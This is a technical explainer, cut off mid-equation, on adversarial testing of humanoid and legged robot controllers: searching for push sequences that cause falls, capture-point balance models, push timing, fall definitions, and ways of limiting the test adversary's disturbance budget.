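# Searching for the disturbances that make legged and humanoid robots fall

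## What does it mean to search for the disturbance that topples a robot?

Most legged robots have two or four legs. A humanoid robot has two, with a torso and arms above them, so its weight sits high over a small area of contact with the ground. It stays upright only while software keeps correcting its posture. This software, called the whole-body controller, coordinates all the robot's joints to keep it balanced as it moves or works. In many current robots, the core of the controller is a policy, which is a trained neural network that maps what the robot senses to what its joints should do.

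A disturbance is any change that the controller did not command, such as a shove, a heavy box, a loose paving stone or a wrong sensor reading. Engineers commonly test controllers by applying random disturbances and counting falls. Adversarial testing instead uses an adversary, a search procedure or second neural network that selects disturbances to make the controller fail. The search runs mostly in simulation, where falls cause no damage, and produces a specific sequence of events that ends with the robot falling.

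### How a learned controller works

The controller runs in a loop that begins with proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joint angles and speeds, orientation and angular velocity. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example for the Unitree G1, a lightweight humanoid with 29 motor-driven joints. Its policy takes in 67 body measurements, its own previous output and a short stretch of the reference motion, which is the recorded or generated movement the robot should reproduce. Fifty times a second, it outputs a target angle for each joint. The policy receives no camera images, so a hole in the floor affects its output only after a foot reaches it.

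A simpler and faster program at the motors, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, turns each target angle into a torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ the speed at which it changes, $K_p$ a stiffness and $K_d$ a damping constant. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target while a damper slowed it down. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) lists Unitree's default values for the G1's knee as $K_p = 300$ and $K_d = 6$. A knee 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) from its target therefore receives a torque of 30 newton-metres, minus 6 newton-metres for every radian per second at which it is moving towards the target.

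This motor loop runs 500 times a second in that work and 200 times a second in *SENTINEL* (2025), another G1 system. Both run the policy 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds. If a push arrives between two policy outputs, only the springs resist it until the next output, and they still pull towards targets computed before the push.

### How the policy comes about

Reinforcement learning finds the policy's rules by trial and error, so nobody writes them by hand. At each step the simulated robot is in a state (the positions and speeds of its parts), the policy produces an action (the joint targets), and a reward function scores the result with a number. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller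 and colleagues, 2021) combined nine reward terms for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The main terms rewarded following the commanded speed, and others penalized high torques, abrupt changes and collisions. The episode ended if the trunk touched the ground.

Trial and error takes a great deal of practice, so robots are trained in simulation, with many copies running at once. Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands on one graphics processor and obtained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *mjlab*, offer a similar set-up for humanoids as free software. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) trained its expert walking policy for the Unitree H1-2, a humanoid with 27 joints, using 4,096 parallel copies and roughly 300 million steps in total. At 50 steps a second, that is about 69 days of walking,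 or 24 minutes per copy. At the upper end, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, used 128 graphics processors for a week to train one G1 policy on 700 hours of recorded human motion.

A simulator never matches the real machine exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains the policy in simulation under randomly drawn physics, noise and pushes so that it cannot depend on one set of conditions. Rudin and colleagues drew the ground friction for each robot between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings and, every ten seconds, changed the trunk's velocity by up to 1 metre per second forwards or backwards and by up to the same amount sideways. Their episodes lasted at most 20 seconds, so the policy practised on isolated pushes with long pauses for recovery, not on five pushes within a single stride. Training that does include rapid series of pushes still optimizes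 an average over random draws, and a sequence that causes one fall in tens of thousands of episodes barely changes that average.

### The search problem

Suppose that training is over and the policy's weights no longer change. The controller is then frozen, and from the adversary's side it is one more part of the physics. The search problem reads:

$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_T}\ \Pr\big(\text{fall}\ \big|\ \pi,\ d_1,\dots,d_T\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad (d_1,\dots,d_T)\in B$$

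The symbol $\pi$ is the frozen policy, $d_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps in the test. The disturbance budget $B$ limits the size, rate of change, duration and number of disturbances the adversary can use. Without these limits the problem is trivial, since a large enough force topples any robot. $\Pr$ is the probability of a fall. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because two tests with the same disturbances may have different sensor noise or slightly different starting poses.

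*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related problem called falsification, which is to find any disturbance sequence that makes the system violate a stated safety property. The survey treats the system as a black box, meaning that the searcher can run and observe it but does not use its inner workings.

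The formula leaves open what counts as a fall and whether the disturbances form a fixed list or a rule. *iGPC* (2026), a study of humanoids that can grab a handrail, counts a fall when a knee, the pelvis, the torso or the head presses on the ground with more than 10 newtons for three consecutive control steps. Luo and colleagues count a failure as soon as the height of the trunk or of a hand or foot differs by more than 0.25 metre from the reference motion. Because an adversary optimizes for whichever definition it is given, one that uses the height criterion may produce many "failures" in which the robot never goes down. A fixed list of disturbances that topples a robot in mid-stride may not topple it if the stride begins a tenth of a second later. Trained adversaries therefore usually follow a rule that maps the robot's current state to the next disturbance, so the formula maximizes over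 rules instead of lists.

The disturbance $d_t$ can enter the control loop through several channels:

- A push applies an outside force to the trunk, an arm or a foot.
- A load shifts the robot's centre of mass, and it can also swing, slip or suddenly drop away.
- Contact forces at the hands act on the whole body when the robot leans on a rail or pushes a box.
- The ground can slope, give way, offer less grip than before or lack a support that the reference motion assumes.
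- A sensor error makes the policy correct a lean that does not exist, or ignore one that does.
- A motor fault leaves a joint weak, locked or late.
- A hostile or careless command asks for a movement that the body cannot perform from its present position.

Most adversaries control only some of these. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses an adversary that alters the G1's sensor readings and joint targets. Each alteration is limited in size, and the adversary is penalized for every step it attacks. Withstanding these attacks does not show that a robot can handle boxes or loose ground.

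### Why random tests miss falls

Suppose a robot falls only if it is pushed from a particular one of 8 directions at each of 5 successive steps. Only one of the $8^5 = 32{,}768$ possible sequences then topples it. A tester who picks sequences at random has about a 3% chance of finding it in 1,000 trials, and needs about 98,000 trials for a 95% chance.

If the tester instead looks at the robot after each push, keeps the direction that left it leaning furthest, and varies only the next push, the search takes 40 tries, eight for each of the five steps. The saving depends entirely on seeing the effect of each push. If the first four have no visible effect, the tester is back to guessing. The example is also simplified. On a real robot, a push from a neighbouring direction often does nearly as much harm, and one second contains 50 policy steps instead of five.

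In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) measured the same effect on a simulated humanoid with 21 joints that had only to stay standing. Their adversary chose the starting pose and applied no pushes. In the median case over five trained agents, random poses produced one fall in about 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall therefore required over 300,000 episodes, more than the training itself had used. The researchers then trained a second network to predict from the starting pose whether the agent would fall. Because the finished agent fell too rarely to supply examples, they used records of earlier versions that fell more often. When they ran only the poses with the highest predicted risk, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. The expected search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, after 70 minutes spent training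 the predictor.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a similar gap for pushes on walking robots. They found it at ETH Zurich with a four-legged robot that random pushes had failed to topple.

A theoretical result gives serious reason not to treat such speed-ups as a general law. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, prove that testing methods that cover the same set of situations and differ only in how often they sample each one are equally efficient on average over all conceivable systems. The proof assumes that the tester knows nothing about the robot, so that every possible behaviour is equally likely. But real robots obey mechanics, similar pushes tend to have similar effects, and an agent late in training may share weaknesses with its earlier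 versions. Guided search has an advantage only when it can use such regularities. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor would not help if the finished agent fell in ways quite unlike its earlier versions.

### Worst case and frequency

Finding a fall and estimating how often falls occur are separate tasks, and they need different evidence. The frequency is an average,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{fall}\}\big],$$

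where $\mathbf{1}\{\text{fall}\}$ equals 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and $p$ describes how often each disturbance sequence $d$ turns up in service. The maximization above contains no $p$ at all. In the example with eight directions, a good adversary succeeds in 100% of its attempts, while random pushes succeed in 0.003%, against one and the same controller. Neither number is the failure rate in service, which depends on what a warehouse or a street does to the robot. An adversary's success rate shows that a weakness exists and that the adversary can reach it reliably.

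Adversarial data can still help estimate how often a robot falls, through importance sampling, if someone supplies $p$. If the adversary tries a certain pose 100 times as often as it would occur naturally, each fall from that pose counts as one hundredth of a fall. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, against 510,000 for random sampling. Finding one fall had taken only 33 episodes. An estimate has to cover every way of falling, but *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on one.

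A published fall rate is the frequency of falls in a particular test, and it changes with the test. In *iGPC*, the policy that used onboard sensing, with a rail in reach, fell in 4.9% of 512 trials when two pushes changed its velocity by 2.0 to 2.5 metres per second, and in 17.2% when the change was 2.5 to 3.0. Even if it had fallen in none of the 512 trials, the result would have been compatible with a true rate of one fall in 170. In tests by Luo and colleagues, SONIC reproduced 123 of 124 motions on the real robot. Cheng and colleagues, who present a competing controller, then ran SONIC in simulation on their own test sets, where it succeeded on 94.1% of ordinary motions and 15.3% of those that involved steps, seats and other supports.

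A controller that survived the worst disturbance sequence in the budget would survive all the others, which an average result cannot show. But search procedures stop when time runs out, so they cannot guarantee that they have found the worst sequence. Weng and colleagues also warn that a robot that passes the more aggressive of two tests may still fail the milder one. Formal verification aims to prove that no sequence in the budget causes a fall by reasoning mathematically about the system instead of sampling its behaviour. According to Corso and colleagues, it has difficulty with large systems.

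Engineers also use the discovered falls to train a stronger controller, which is then no longer frozen. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, they train a controller and its adversary against each other, in turn or together. Zhang and colleagues train the attack network for several rounds against a fixed policy, then train the policy against a fixed attack network, and repeat. Each fall found during this process is a failure of the policy with the weights it had at that moment. To judge the finished policy, a tester has to freeze it and start a new search, since old failures are poor evidence about a controller that has practised on them. For one of their humanoids, Uesato and colleagues replayed all the starting poses that had caused falls during training, and the agent stayed standing every time, although it still fell from other poses.

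## How close is a robot to falling, and why does the timing of a push matter?

A push can bring a robot close to falling without knocking it over. A search that builds up a harmful sequence push by push has to measure how close the robot is to falling. Trunk tilt is a poor measure, because an upright robot moving fast sideways can be in more danger than a leaning one that is swinging back upright. Engineers therefore use a simple model of balance that combines position with speed. The model also predicts that the same push does more or less harm depending on when in the stride it arrives.

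### The inverted pendulum and the capture point

The linear inverted pendulum replaces the whole robot with one mass $m$ on a weightless leg. The leg changes length so that the mass stays at a constant height $z$ above flat ground. Let $x$ be the horizontal position of the mass and $u$ the point where the leg meets the ground. Since the mass neither rises nor sinks, the vertical part of the leg's force equals the weight $mg$. The force points along the leg, so its horizontal part is $mg\,(x-u)/z$. Dividing by $m$ gives the horizontal acceleration:

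$$\ddot x = \omega^2 (x-u), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/z}$$

The further the mass is from its support, the faster it accelerates away. With the centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground, $\omega$ is 3.74 per second.

The capture point is the spot on the ground where the robot would have to step to come to rest. In this model it lies at

$$\xi = x + \frac{\dot x}{\omega}.$$

Differentiating this and inserting the acceleration from above yields two simpler equations:

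$$\dot x = \omega(\xi - x), \qquad \dot\xi = \omega(\xi - u)$$

According to the first, the mass always moves towards the capture point. According to the second, the capture point moves away from the support point, and its speed is proportional to the distance between them. If $\xi_0$ is its position at time zero, then

$$\xi(t) = u + (\xi_0 - u)\,e^{\omega t}.$$

If the robot puts its foot exactly on the capture point, the distance stays zero and the mass comes to rest above the foot. Any nonzero distance doubles every 0.19 seconds at this height, so it grows by about 8% between the actions of a policy that acts every 20 milliseconds. Many papers call $\xi$ the divergent component of motion.

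*Learning to Improve Capture Steps for Disturbance Rejection in Humanoid Soccer* (Missura, Münstermann and colleagues, 2018) draws the same boundary for sideways balance using energy. The pendulum's energy per kilogram is $\tfrac12\dot y^2 - \tfrac12\omega^2 y^2$, where $y$ is the sideways distance of the mass from the supporting foot. If this energy is negative, a mass moving towards the foot turns back before reaching it. If it is positive, the mass passes over the foot and the robot tips sideways. The energy of the approaching mass is zero exactly when its capture point lies on the foot.

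### States from which a fall is avoidable

A real foot covers an area, and the robot can shift the pressure under its sole, which moves $u$ within that area. While the capture point lies under the foot, the robot can stop without stepping. *Enhancing Model-Based Step Adaptation for Push Recovery through Reinforcement Learning* (Egle, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated Kangaroo, a 40 kg humanoid whose feet measure 21 by 9 centimetres. From the middle of a foot this size, the capture point can move about 10 centimetres forwards or 4.5 centimetres sideways before the robot has to step.

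A state is capturable in $N$ steps if the robot can come to rest after at most $N$ steps. Allowing any number of steps gives the outer limit, which Khadiv, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation*, turn into a rule for choosing the next step. Let $b$ be the distance from the support point to the capture point just after a foot has landed. During the next step, of duration $T$, this distance grows by the factor $e^{\omega T}$, and a step of length $L$ then reduces it by $L$:

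$$b_{\text{next}} = b\,e^{\omega T} - L$$

The best the robot can do is take its longest step $L_{\max}$ in its shortest time $T_{\min}$. The distance then stays the same from step to step if

$$b_{\max} = \frac{L_{\max}}{e^{\omega T_{\min}} - 1}.$$

If $b$ exceeds this value by a small amount $\epsilon$, the excess after the best possible step is $\epsilon\,e^{\omega T_{\min}}$, and it grows with each further step, so the robot cannot recover. Below the limit, at least one choice of step keeps the distance bounded. This holds for walking forwards, but when the robot steps sideways, its legs can block each other and the limits differ between the two directions.

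In this formula, $b_{\max}$ depends strongly on how quickly the robot can step. Khadiv and colleagues modelled a robot with its centre of mass at 0.8 m and steps of up to 0.5 m. With a shortest step time of 0.2 seconds, $b_{\max}$ is 0.49 m. For the full simulated robot, they raised the shortest step time to 0.3 seconds because its legs could not accelerate fast enough, and the same formula gives 0.27 m.

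The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some course of action avoids a fall. It generally cannot be computed for a complete humanoid. In *Imprecise dynamic walking with time-projection control*, Faraji, Müllhaupt and Ijspeert (2018) approximated it for a model with the dimensions of the humanoid Atlas and three linked pendulums representing the torso and two legs. They counted a state as viable if the robot could stop within six steps, with hip torques of at most 260 newton-metres and feet landing no more than 0.8 leg lengths from the hip. The set shrank considerably when they shifted mass from the torso to the legs.

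A frozen policy can keep the robot from falling in only part of the viable set, because it may respond badly in a state from which another controller could recover. If an adversary's disturbances push the robot out of the viable set, retraining can help only by keeping it from leaving. A fall that begins in a viable state is due to a fault in the policy's response.

### The zero-moment point

An older measure looks at the foot instead of the body's motion. The ground presses on a sole in many places, and the zero-moment point is the one point at which a single force could replace all this pressure without tipping the foot. Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, calculate it from the vertical force $F_z$ and the moments $\tau_x$ and $\tau_y$ about the middle of the foot:

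$$x^{\text{zmp}} = -\frac{\tau_y}{F_z}, \qquad y^{\text{zmp}} = \frac{\tau_x}{F_z}$$

The foot stays flat as long as $|x^{\text{zmp}}| \le L_x$ and $|y^{\text{zmp}}| \le L_y$, where $L_x$ is half the sole's length and $L_y$ is half its width. The stability margin is the distance from the zero-moment point to the nearest edge of the sole.

This margin can mislead in both directions. A robot that rolls over its toes in a normal stride has a margin of zero and is not falling. A robot whose capture point is already a metre ahead may still have a large margin, because its foot is flat and the pressure is in the middle. The margin is no use when the supporting foot slides, because the robot cannot steer the pressure under it. Khadiv and colleagues pushed the supporting foot of a simulated humanoid until it slid, and the robot recovered by changing where and when it stepped, even after an impulse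 of 279 newton-seconds on the foot.

### Arms, rotation and handholds

The pendulum model has no arms and does not rotate. A real robot can swing its arms or bend at the hips. While this adds rotation to its body, the force from the ground can point past the centre of mass and brake the robot harder than the pendulum model allows. A push above the centre of mass also makes the trunk rotate, but $\xi$ does not include this rotation.

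*ADP* (Adversarial Dynamics Priors; Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how much rotation matters. It trained a policy for the Unitree G1 using a second network, which rewarded the policy when its momentum, foot forces and foot contacts resembled those of computed reference walks. ("Adversarial" refers to this network, which applies no disturbances.) The trained policy stayed up in 91.4% of push tests. The figure was 45.3% when the second network did not receive the robot's angular momentum, and 30.5% when it did not receive the signal for which foot was on the ground. These results show what helps in training, but they do not prove that a tester's measure of how close the robot is to falling needs the same quantities.

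The team also compared how quickly different measures responded to a 3 m/s push. A measure based on momentum and contact forces rose halfway to its peak within 20 milliseconds, while one based on joint angles and speeds took 160 milliseconds. In that time, a capture-point error grows by about 80% if the robot's center of mass is 0.7 m high. An adversary that scores each push by the robot's posture therefore gets its feedback late.

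Using the hands for support complicates both the capture point and the zero-moment point. If a 35 kg robot pulls on a rail with 50 newtons at the height of its centre of mass, its acceleration changes as much as it would if the support point moved 10 centimetres. The capture point calculated from the feet alone is then wrong by enough to matter, and the error reverses direction if the grip slips. The zero-moment point of the feet is also incomplete, because it describes tipping about the edge of a sole, and a robot that leans on a rail or a table also has supports at other heights, each with its own limit.

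### One push at two moments

An impulse of 17.5 newton-seconds changes the velocity of a 35 kg robot by 17.5/35 = 0.5 metres per second. The push has not yet changed the robot's position, so if its centre of mass is at a height of 0.7 m, the capture point jumps by $0.5/\omega$ = 0.5/3.74, or 0.13 m. Because the pendulum's equations are linear, this deviation from the undisturbed walk grows by the factor $e^{\omega t}$, regardless of how the robot was walking before the push.

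The deviation reaches about 0.41 m by touchdown if the push comes 0.3 seconds before the swinging foot lands, but only 0.16 m if it comes 0.05 seconds before. To cancel the push in a single step, the foot has to land that same distance from its planned position, so the earlier push requires a correction about two and a half times as large.

The robot also has to move its foot to the new landing point in time, which is harder after a late push. Moving the foot an extra 0.41 m in the 0.3 seconds left after the early push requires an average speed of 1.4 metres per second, while moving it an extra 0.16 m in the 0.05 seconds left after the late push requires 3.2. If the foot speeds up for half of the remaining time and brakes for the other half, it needs an acceleration of about 18 metres per second squared after the early push and 258, or 26 times gravity, after the late one. An ordinary humanoid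 leg is unlikely to be able to move the foot that abruptly.

After a late push, the foot therefore lands about where it was already headed, and the error carries over into the next step. The deviation at the end of that next step is 0.50 m if the step takes 0.3 seconds and 1.05 m if it takes 0.5 seconds. A push too late to affect one step thus acts as a very early push on the next. The most harmful moment depends on how fast the robot can redirect a foot in flight and how soon it can start another step, neither of which can be calculated from the pendulum equation.

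The duration of a push also matters, so two tests with the same impulse can differ in difficulty. If the same 17.5 newton-seconds are spread evenly over the last 0.3 seconds of the step, the deviation at touchdown is 0.25 m instead of 0.41 m, because most of the impulse comes later and the deviation has less time to grow.

### What the timing experiments found

Faraji and colleagues pushed their three-pendulum model with a constant force, varied when the push began and ended, and measured how far the model had strayed from stepping in place at the next three touchdowns. A push of the same force and duration could cause a larger deviation early in a step than late. Longer pushes caused larger deviations, especially if they began early. This fits the calculation above, because at constant force a longer push delivers more impulse. The experiment did not count falls.

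Part of the timing effect came from the controller. A controller that corrects the footstep only once per step can't respond to a push that arrives just after a correction until the next one is due. One version that worked this way had strayed almost as far by the first touchdown as a model with no correction, and it overshot on the second step. The team's own method, time-projection control, recalculated the footstep continuously and avoided the overshoot.

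The swinging foot needs time to settle before it lands, which limits late corrections. In the same work, Faraji and colleagues tuned their controller so that the foot settled during the last 20% of each step, which is 0.1 seconds at two steps per second. Shortening this period risks the foot striking the ground while still moving forwards. The leg's inertia also mattered in ordinary walking. A rule based on the single-mass capture point performed almost as well as their controller at slow speeds, but its steps became markedly irregular at three steps per second because it did not account for the swinging foot's position and speed.

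A robot can also change when its foot lands. Khadiv and colleagues pushed a simulated humanoid sideways and found that it withstood at most 20 newton-seconds with a fixed step duration and 117 when it could adapt the duration. Step timing alone may not explain this nearly sixfold difference, because the robot was walking forwards in the first test and stepping in place in the second, and the pushes lasted 0.1 and 0.3 seconds respectively. In a cleaner comparison using only the pendulum model, the adaptive controller outperformed an established method that plans several steps ahead at a fixed rhythm. The established method matched it exactly when set to the shortest possible step time. The advantage therefore came from fast steps, and planning further ahead added nothing. Always stepping at top speed, however, would strain the motors, waste energy and make uneven ground more dangerous.

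Missura and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simulated 13.5 kg robot that stepped on the spot. They tested each of four controllers with 400 random sideways pushes of up to 9 newton-seconds. A controller that ignored the pushes coped with about 3 newton-seconds. One that corrected only the timing of the steps did much better, and adding corrections of step length, or a learned adjustment on top, made no significant further difference. They attribute this to mistimed leg movements adding to the disturbance. If the controller treats the leg the robot is standing on as the swinging leg and shortens it, the body tips further towards that side, and the robot can fall after a push it would otherwise have survived.

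Egle and colleagues mapped the largest push in each direction that the robot Kangaroo could recover from during four parts of its gait: the first and second halves of the time on both feet, and the first and second halves of the time on one foot. Kangaroo walked at 0.3 metres per second and received pushes of 200 to 800 newtons for 0.1 seconds, enough to change its speed by 0.5 to 2 metres per second. Their controller, in which a trained network adjusts the step timing and the area where the foot may land, withstood larger pushes than the purely model-based version in all four parts. In every case, the robot could recover from larger backward pushes than forward ones because it was already moving forwards.

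These contours only partly support the pendulum's prediction. Egle and colleagues discuss the improvement from their controller but do not say which part of the gait is weakest. Each part also pools pushes over half a phase, although the capture-point error changes quickly within that time. The contour is a smooth boundary that a classifier fitted between survived and failed trials, using 1,000 random pushes. A narrow range of push directions and timings that topples the robot could therefore lie inside the contour without changing its shape.

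### Why one side is weaker than the other

Li and colleagues tested the simulated G1 as it walked forwards at 0.1 metres per second, under a controller that replans foot forces and the next footstep 100 times a second. They pushed its torso for 0.12 seconds at a time, increasing the force with each push until the robot fell. It withstood 245 newtons from behind and 205 from the front. Sideways, it withstood 175 newtons from left to right but only 80, the lowest force tried, from right to left.

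The paper attributes the difference to which leg carried the weight when the push began, but it reverses the geometry. When the left leg is on the ground, a push to the right moves the body away from that leg and towards the side where the free right foot can land. A push to the left moves the body over the supporting leg, where the right foot can follow only by crossing in front of or behind the left. The paper claims instead that a push to the right moves the body towards the left leg, which can resist directly, and that a push to the left moves it away.

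Khadiv and colleagues found the same weak side. They explain that a push over the supporting foot leaves less room to step because the legs would collide. Crossing the legs can recover some of this room. The network of Egle and colleagues rotates the permitted landing area around the supporting foot by up to 90 degrees. With it, Kangaroo withstood a 450-newton push to the left by stepping across, and regained its balance in about 0.55 seconds.

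Li and colleagues applied every push at the same instant, 15.0 seconds into the walk. For a symmetrical robot, the strong and weak sides should swap half a stride later, when the other leg carries the weight. A tester who pushed only from the left at that instant would have reported more than twice the true sideways limit. Even 80 newtons may be too high for the robot's weakest moment, since nobody searched for that moment. The controller also received the exact force of each push, which a real robot would have to estimate.

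### Scores for comparing controllers

The simplest score is the fall rate, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the pushes. Missura and colleagues therefore plotted the probability of a fall against the impulse, which shows the impulse at which falls begin and how steeply their probability rises. Survival time, the time until the first fall, suits tests with repeated pushes in which the robot eventually falls in most runs. If the robot is still standing when a 20-second test ends, the test doesn't show how much longer it would have stayed up.

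A light push at a bad moment can topple a robot that withstood a stronger push at a better moment. If a test is summarized only by the smallest force that made the robot fall, readers may wrongly assume that the robot survives every weaker push.

Lee and colleagues allow for chance by using a score, $J_{80}$, which is the largest impulse at which the robot still stays up in more than 80% of trials, averaged over pushes from four directions. To simulate a push, they instantly changed the G1's velocity by between 1.5 and 4.5 metres per second, in steps of 0.5. Each step corresponds to 16.5 newton-seconds for the 33 kg robot. Their policy scored 115.5 newton-seconds, and AMP, a similar method that rewards natural-looking joint movements instead of natural dynamics, scored 99, so the reported gain of 16.7% is a single step.

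The AMP result is also inconsistent, because a $J_{80}$ of 99 newton-seconds requires the policy to stay up in 80% of trials at that impulse, but it stayed up in only 73.4%. The two figures could differ because they came from separate runs. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 32 trials in each of four directions. With so few trials, a rate near 75% is uncertain by about 7 or 8 percentage points either way.

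Averaging survival rates over push directions hides the kind of weakness that Li and colleagues found. For example, a policy that survives every push from three directions but only a quarter of pushes from the fourth averages 81% and passes, even though an adversary that always chose the fourth direction would make the robot fall in three quarters of trials.

Lee and colleagues report that their policy recovered 47.9% faster than AMP, but most of this apparent gain may come from having fewer falls, because each fall entered the average recovery time as a fixed penalty. If every trial without a fall took 1.7 seconds with either policy, and every fall counted as 11 seconds, the averages would be 2.5 seconds for their policy and 4.2 for AMP, compared with the reported 2.48 and 4.76.

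Both teams tested a simulated G1. The best result from Li and colleagues was 245 newtons for 0.12 seconds, or 29 newton-seconds, about a quarter of the 115.5 newton-seconds that Lee and colleagues reported. This difference does not show which controller is better, because the teams used pushes of different durations, treated direction differently in their scores, and defined a fall differently. Lee and colleagues also do not state at what point in the stride they pushed the robot.

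### What counts as a fall

Li and colleagues count a fall as soon as any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground. Lee and colleagues count one if the torso touches something, if the robot's base at the pelvis drops below 0.30 m, or if the body tilts forwards, backwards or sideways by more than about 53 degrees. The following invented cases show where the rules part:

| How the push ends | Li and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
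|---|---|---|
| One knee touches the floor, the pelvis stays at 0.40 m, the trunk leans 30 degrees, and the robot rises again | Fall | No fall |
| The trunk leans 55 degrees, only the feet touch the floor, and the robot recovers with two quick steps | No fall | Fall |
| The robot sinks into a deep squat with the pelvis at 0.28 m and stands up again | No fall | Fall |
| The torso hits the floor | Fall | Fall |

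Other rules lie in between, such as the one in *iGPC*, which allows brief knee contacts. Egle and colleagues count a fall when the centre of mass drops below a height they do not specify. None of these rules measures how hard a part of the robot hits the ground.

The definition of a fall can change the result of a comparison. Suppose a robot receives 100 pushes of one size. It stays on its feet in 78 cases, briefly touches the floor with a knee in 10 and lands on its torso in 12. Its success rate is 88% under the rule of Lee and colleagues, which passes the 80% threshold, but only 78% under the rule of Li and colleagues, which does not. Its $J_{80}$ is therefore lower under the second rule by at least one step of the scale, or 16.5 newton-seconds, which is as much as the reported advantage of ADP over AMP.

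## Which disturbances are plausible enough to count?

Shi and colleagues give a force of 10,000 newtons as an example of an attack too extreme to be informative. It accelerates a 50 kg robot at 20 times gravity and changes its speed by 4 metres per second within one 20-millisecond control step. Every controller fails under it, so the test cannot separate good controllers from bad ones. A limit on the disturbance so tight that every controller passes has the same problem. Between these extremes, the kind of limit matters as much as its size, because each kind leaves the adversary different ways to attack.

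### Ways to limit an adversary

The simplest limit is a cap on the size of the disturbance at every step:

$$|d_t| \le d_{\max}$$

A cap excludes extreme values but lets the adversary push at full strength for the whole test. Under a 50-newton cap, a ten-second push can deliver 500 newton-seconds. If the cap applies to each horizontal axis separately, a diagonal push can be 41% stronger than the stated limit.

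A limit on the rate of change restricts the difference between successive steps:

$$|d_{t+1}-d_t| \le r\,d_{\max}$$

Shi and colleagues set $r = 0.1$ for steps of 20 milliseconds, so a disturbance needs at least 0.2 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum and 0.4 seconds to swing from its maximum in one direction to its maximum in the other. This limit allows rhythmic forces and slow changes such as sensor drift, but it excludes collisions, because most of a collision's force can arrive within a few hundredths of a second.

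A budget can also restrict the total over the whole test, either as impulse or as a sum of squares:

$$\sum_t |F_t|\,\Delta t \le J_{\max} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t F_t^2\,\Delta t \le E_{\max}$$

The first version adds up pushes regardless of direction, so opposite pushes don't cancel. It permits short, violent pushes, since 17.5 newton-seconds can arrive as 175 newtons for 0.1 seconds or as 875 newtons for a single control step. Engineers often call the second version an energy limit, though it isn't measured in joules. It counts the single-step push five times as much toward the limit as the longer one, so the adversary gains by spreading its force over time.

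A limit on the number of attacked steps has the form

$$\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{d_t \neq 0\} \le k.$$

A limit on the number of time steps the adversary can attack lets it choose the moments when the robot is most vulnerable. Five attacked time steps amount to 0.1 seconds of pushing, either all at once or spread over several strides. The limit does not restrict the size of a push, so a separate cap is needed for that. Zhang and colleagues use a softer version, in which the adversary is penalized for each time step it attacks.

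Trained adversaries tend to jump between the two ends of their permitted range. Sensor errors on real robots rarely do that, so Shi and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the adversary's objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta^i\|_\infty$$

Here $r_t$ is the adversary's reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\theta^i$ contains the weights of the network's $i$-th layer. The norm $\|\theta^i\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one unit of that layer. For common network types, the product of these norms bounds how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input. The factor $\lambda$ sets how heavily a large product is penalized. An abrupt attack can still be worthwhile if it causes enough falls to outweigh the penalty. The output can also jump when the robot's state jumps, for instance as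 a foot strikes the ground.

Finally, a budget can use the probability $p$ of each disturbance, estimated from measurements:

$$-\sum_t \log p(d_t) \le c$$

This limit permits one very rare disturbance or several moderately rare ones, but not a long run of coincidences. If the disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the summed negative log-likelihood equals a constant plus $\sum_t d_t^2/2\sigma^2$. Limiting the likelihood then amounts to limiting the sum of squared disturbances, with the scale set by the measured $\sigma$. However, independence is a poor assumption because real pushes and sensor errors persist over many steps. Under this assumption, a steady error is as likely as one of the same size that alternates rapidly in sign.

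### Converting between units

Some papers give pushes in newtons, others in newton-seconds, and many as a sudden change in velocity. For a short push, the conversion is

$$J = F\,t = m\,\Delta v,$$

where $J$ is the impulse and $\Delta v$ the change in velocity. For a 35 kg robot, the 17.5 newton-seconds above amount to a jump of 0.5 metres per second, while a jump of 3 metres per second takes 105 newton-seconds, or 1,050 newtons for 0.1 seconds. The conversion assumes that the whole robot takes on the new speed.

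For long pushes, impulse is the wrong measure. In the pendulum model, a constant force moves the capture point by

$$\delta\xi = \frac{F}{m\omega^2}\left(e^{\omega t}-1\right)$$

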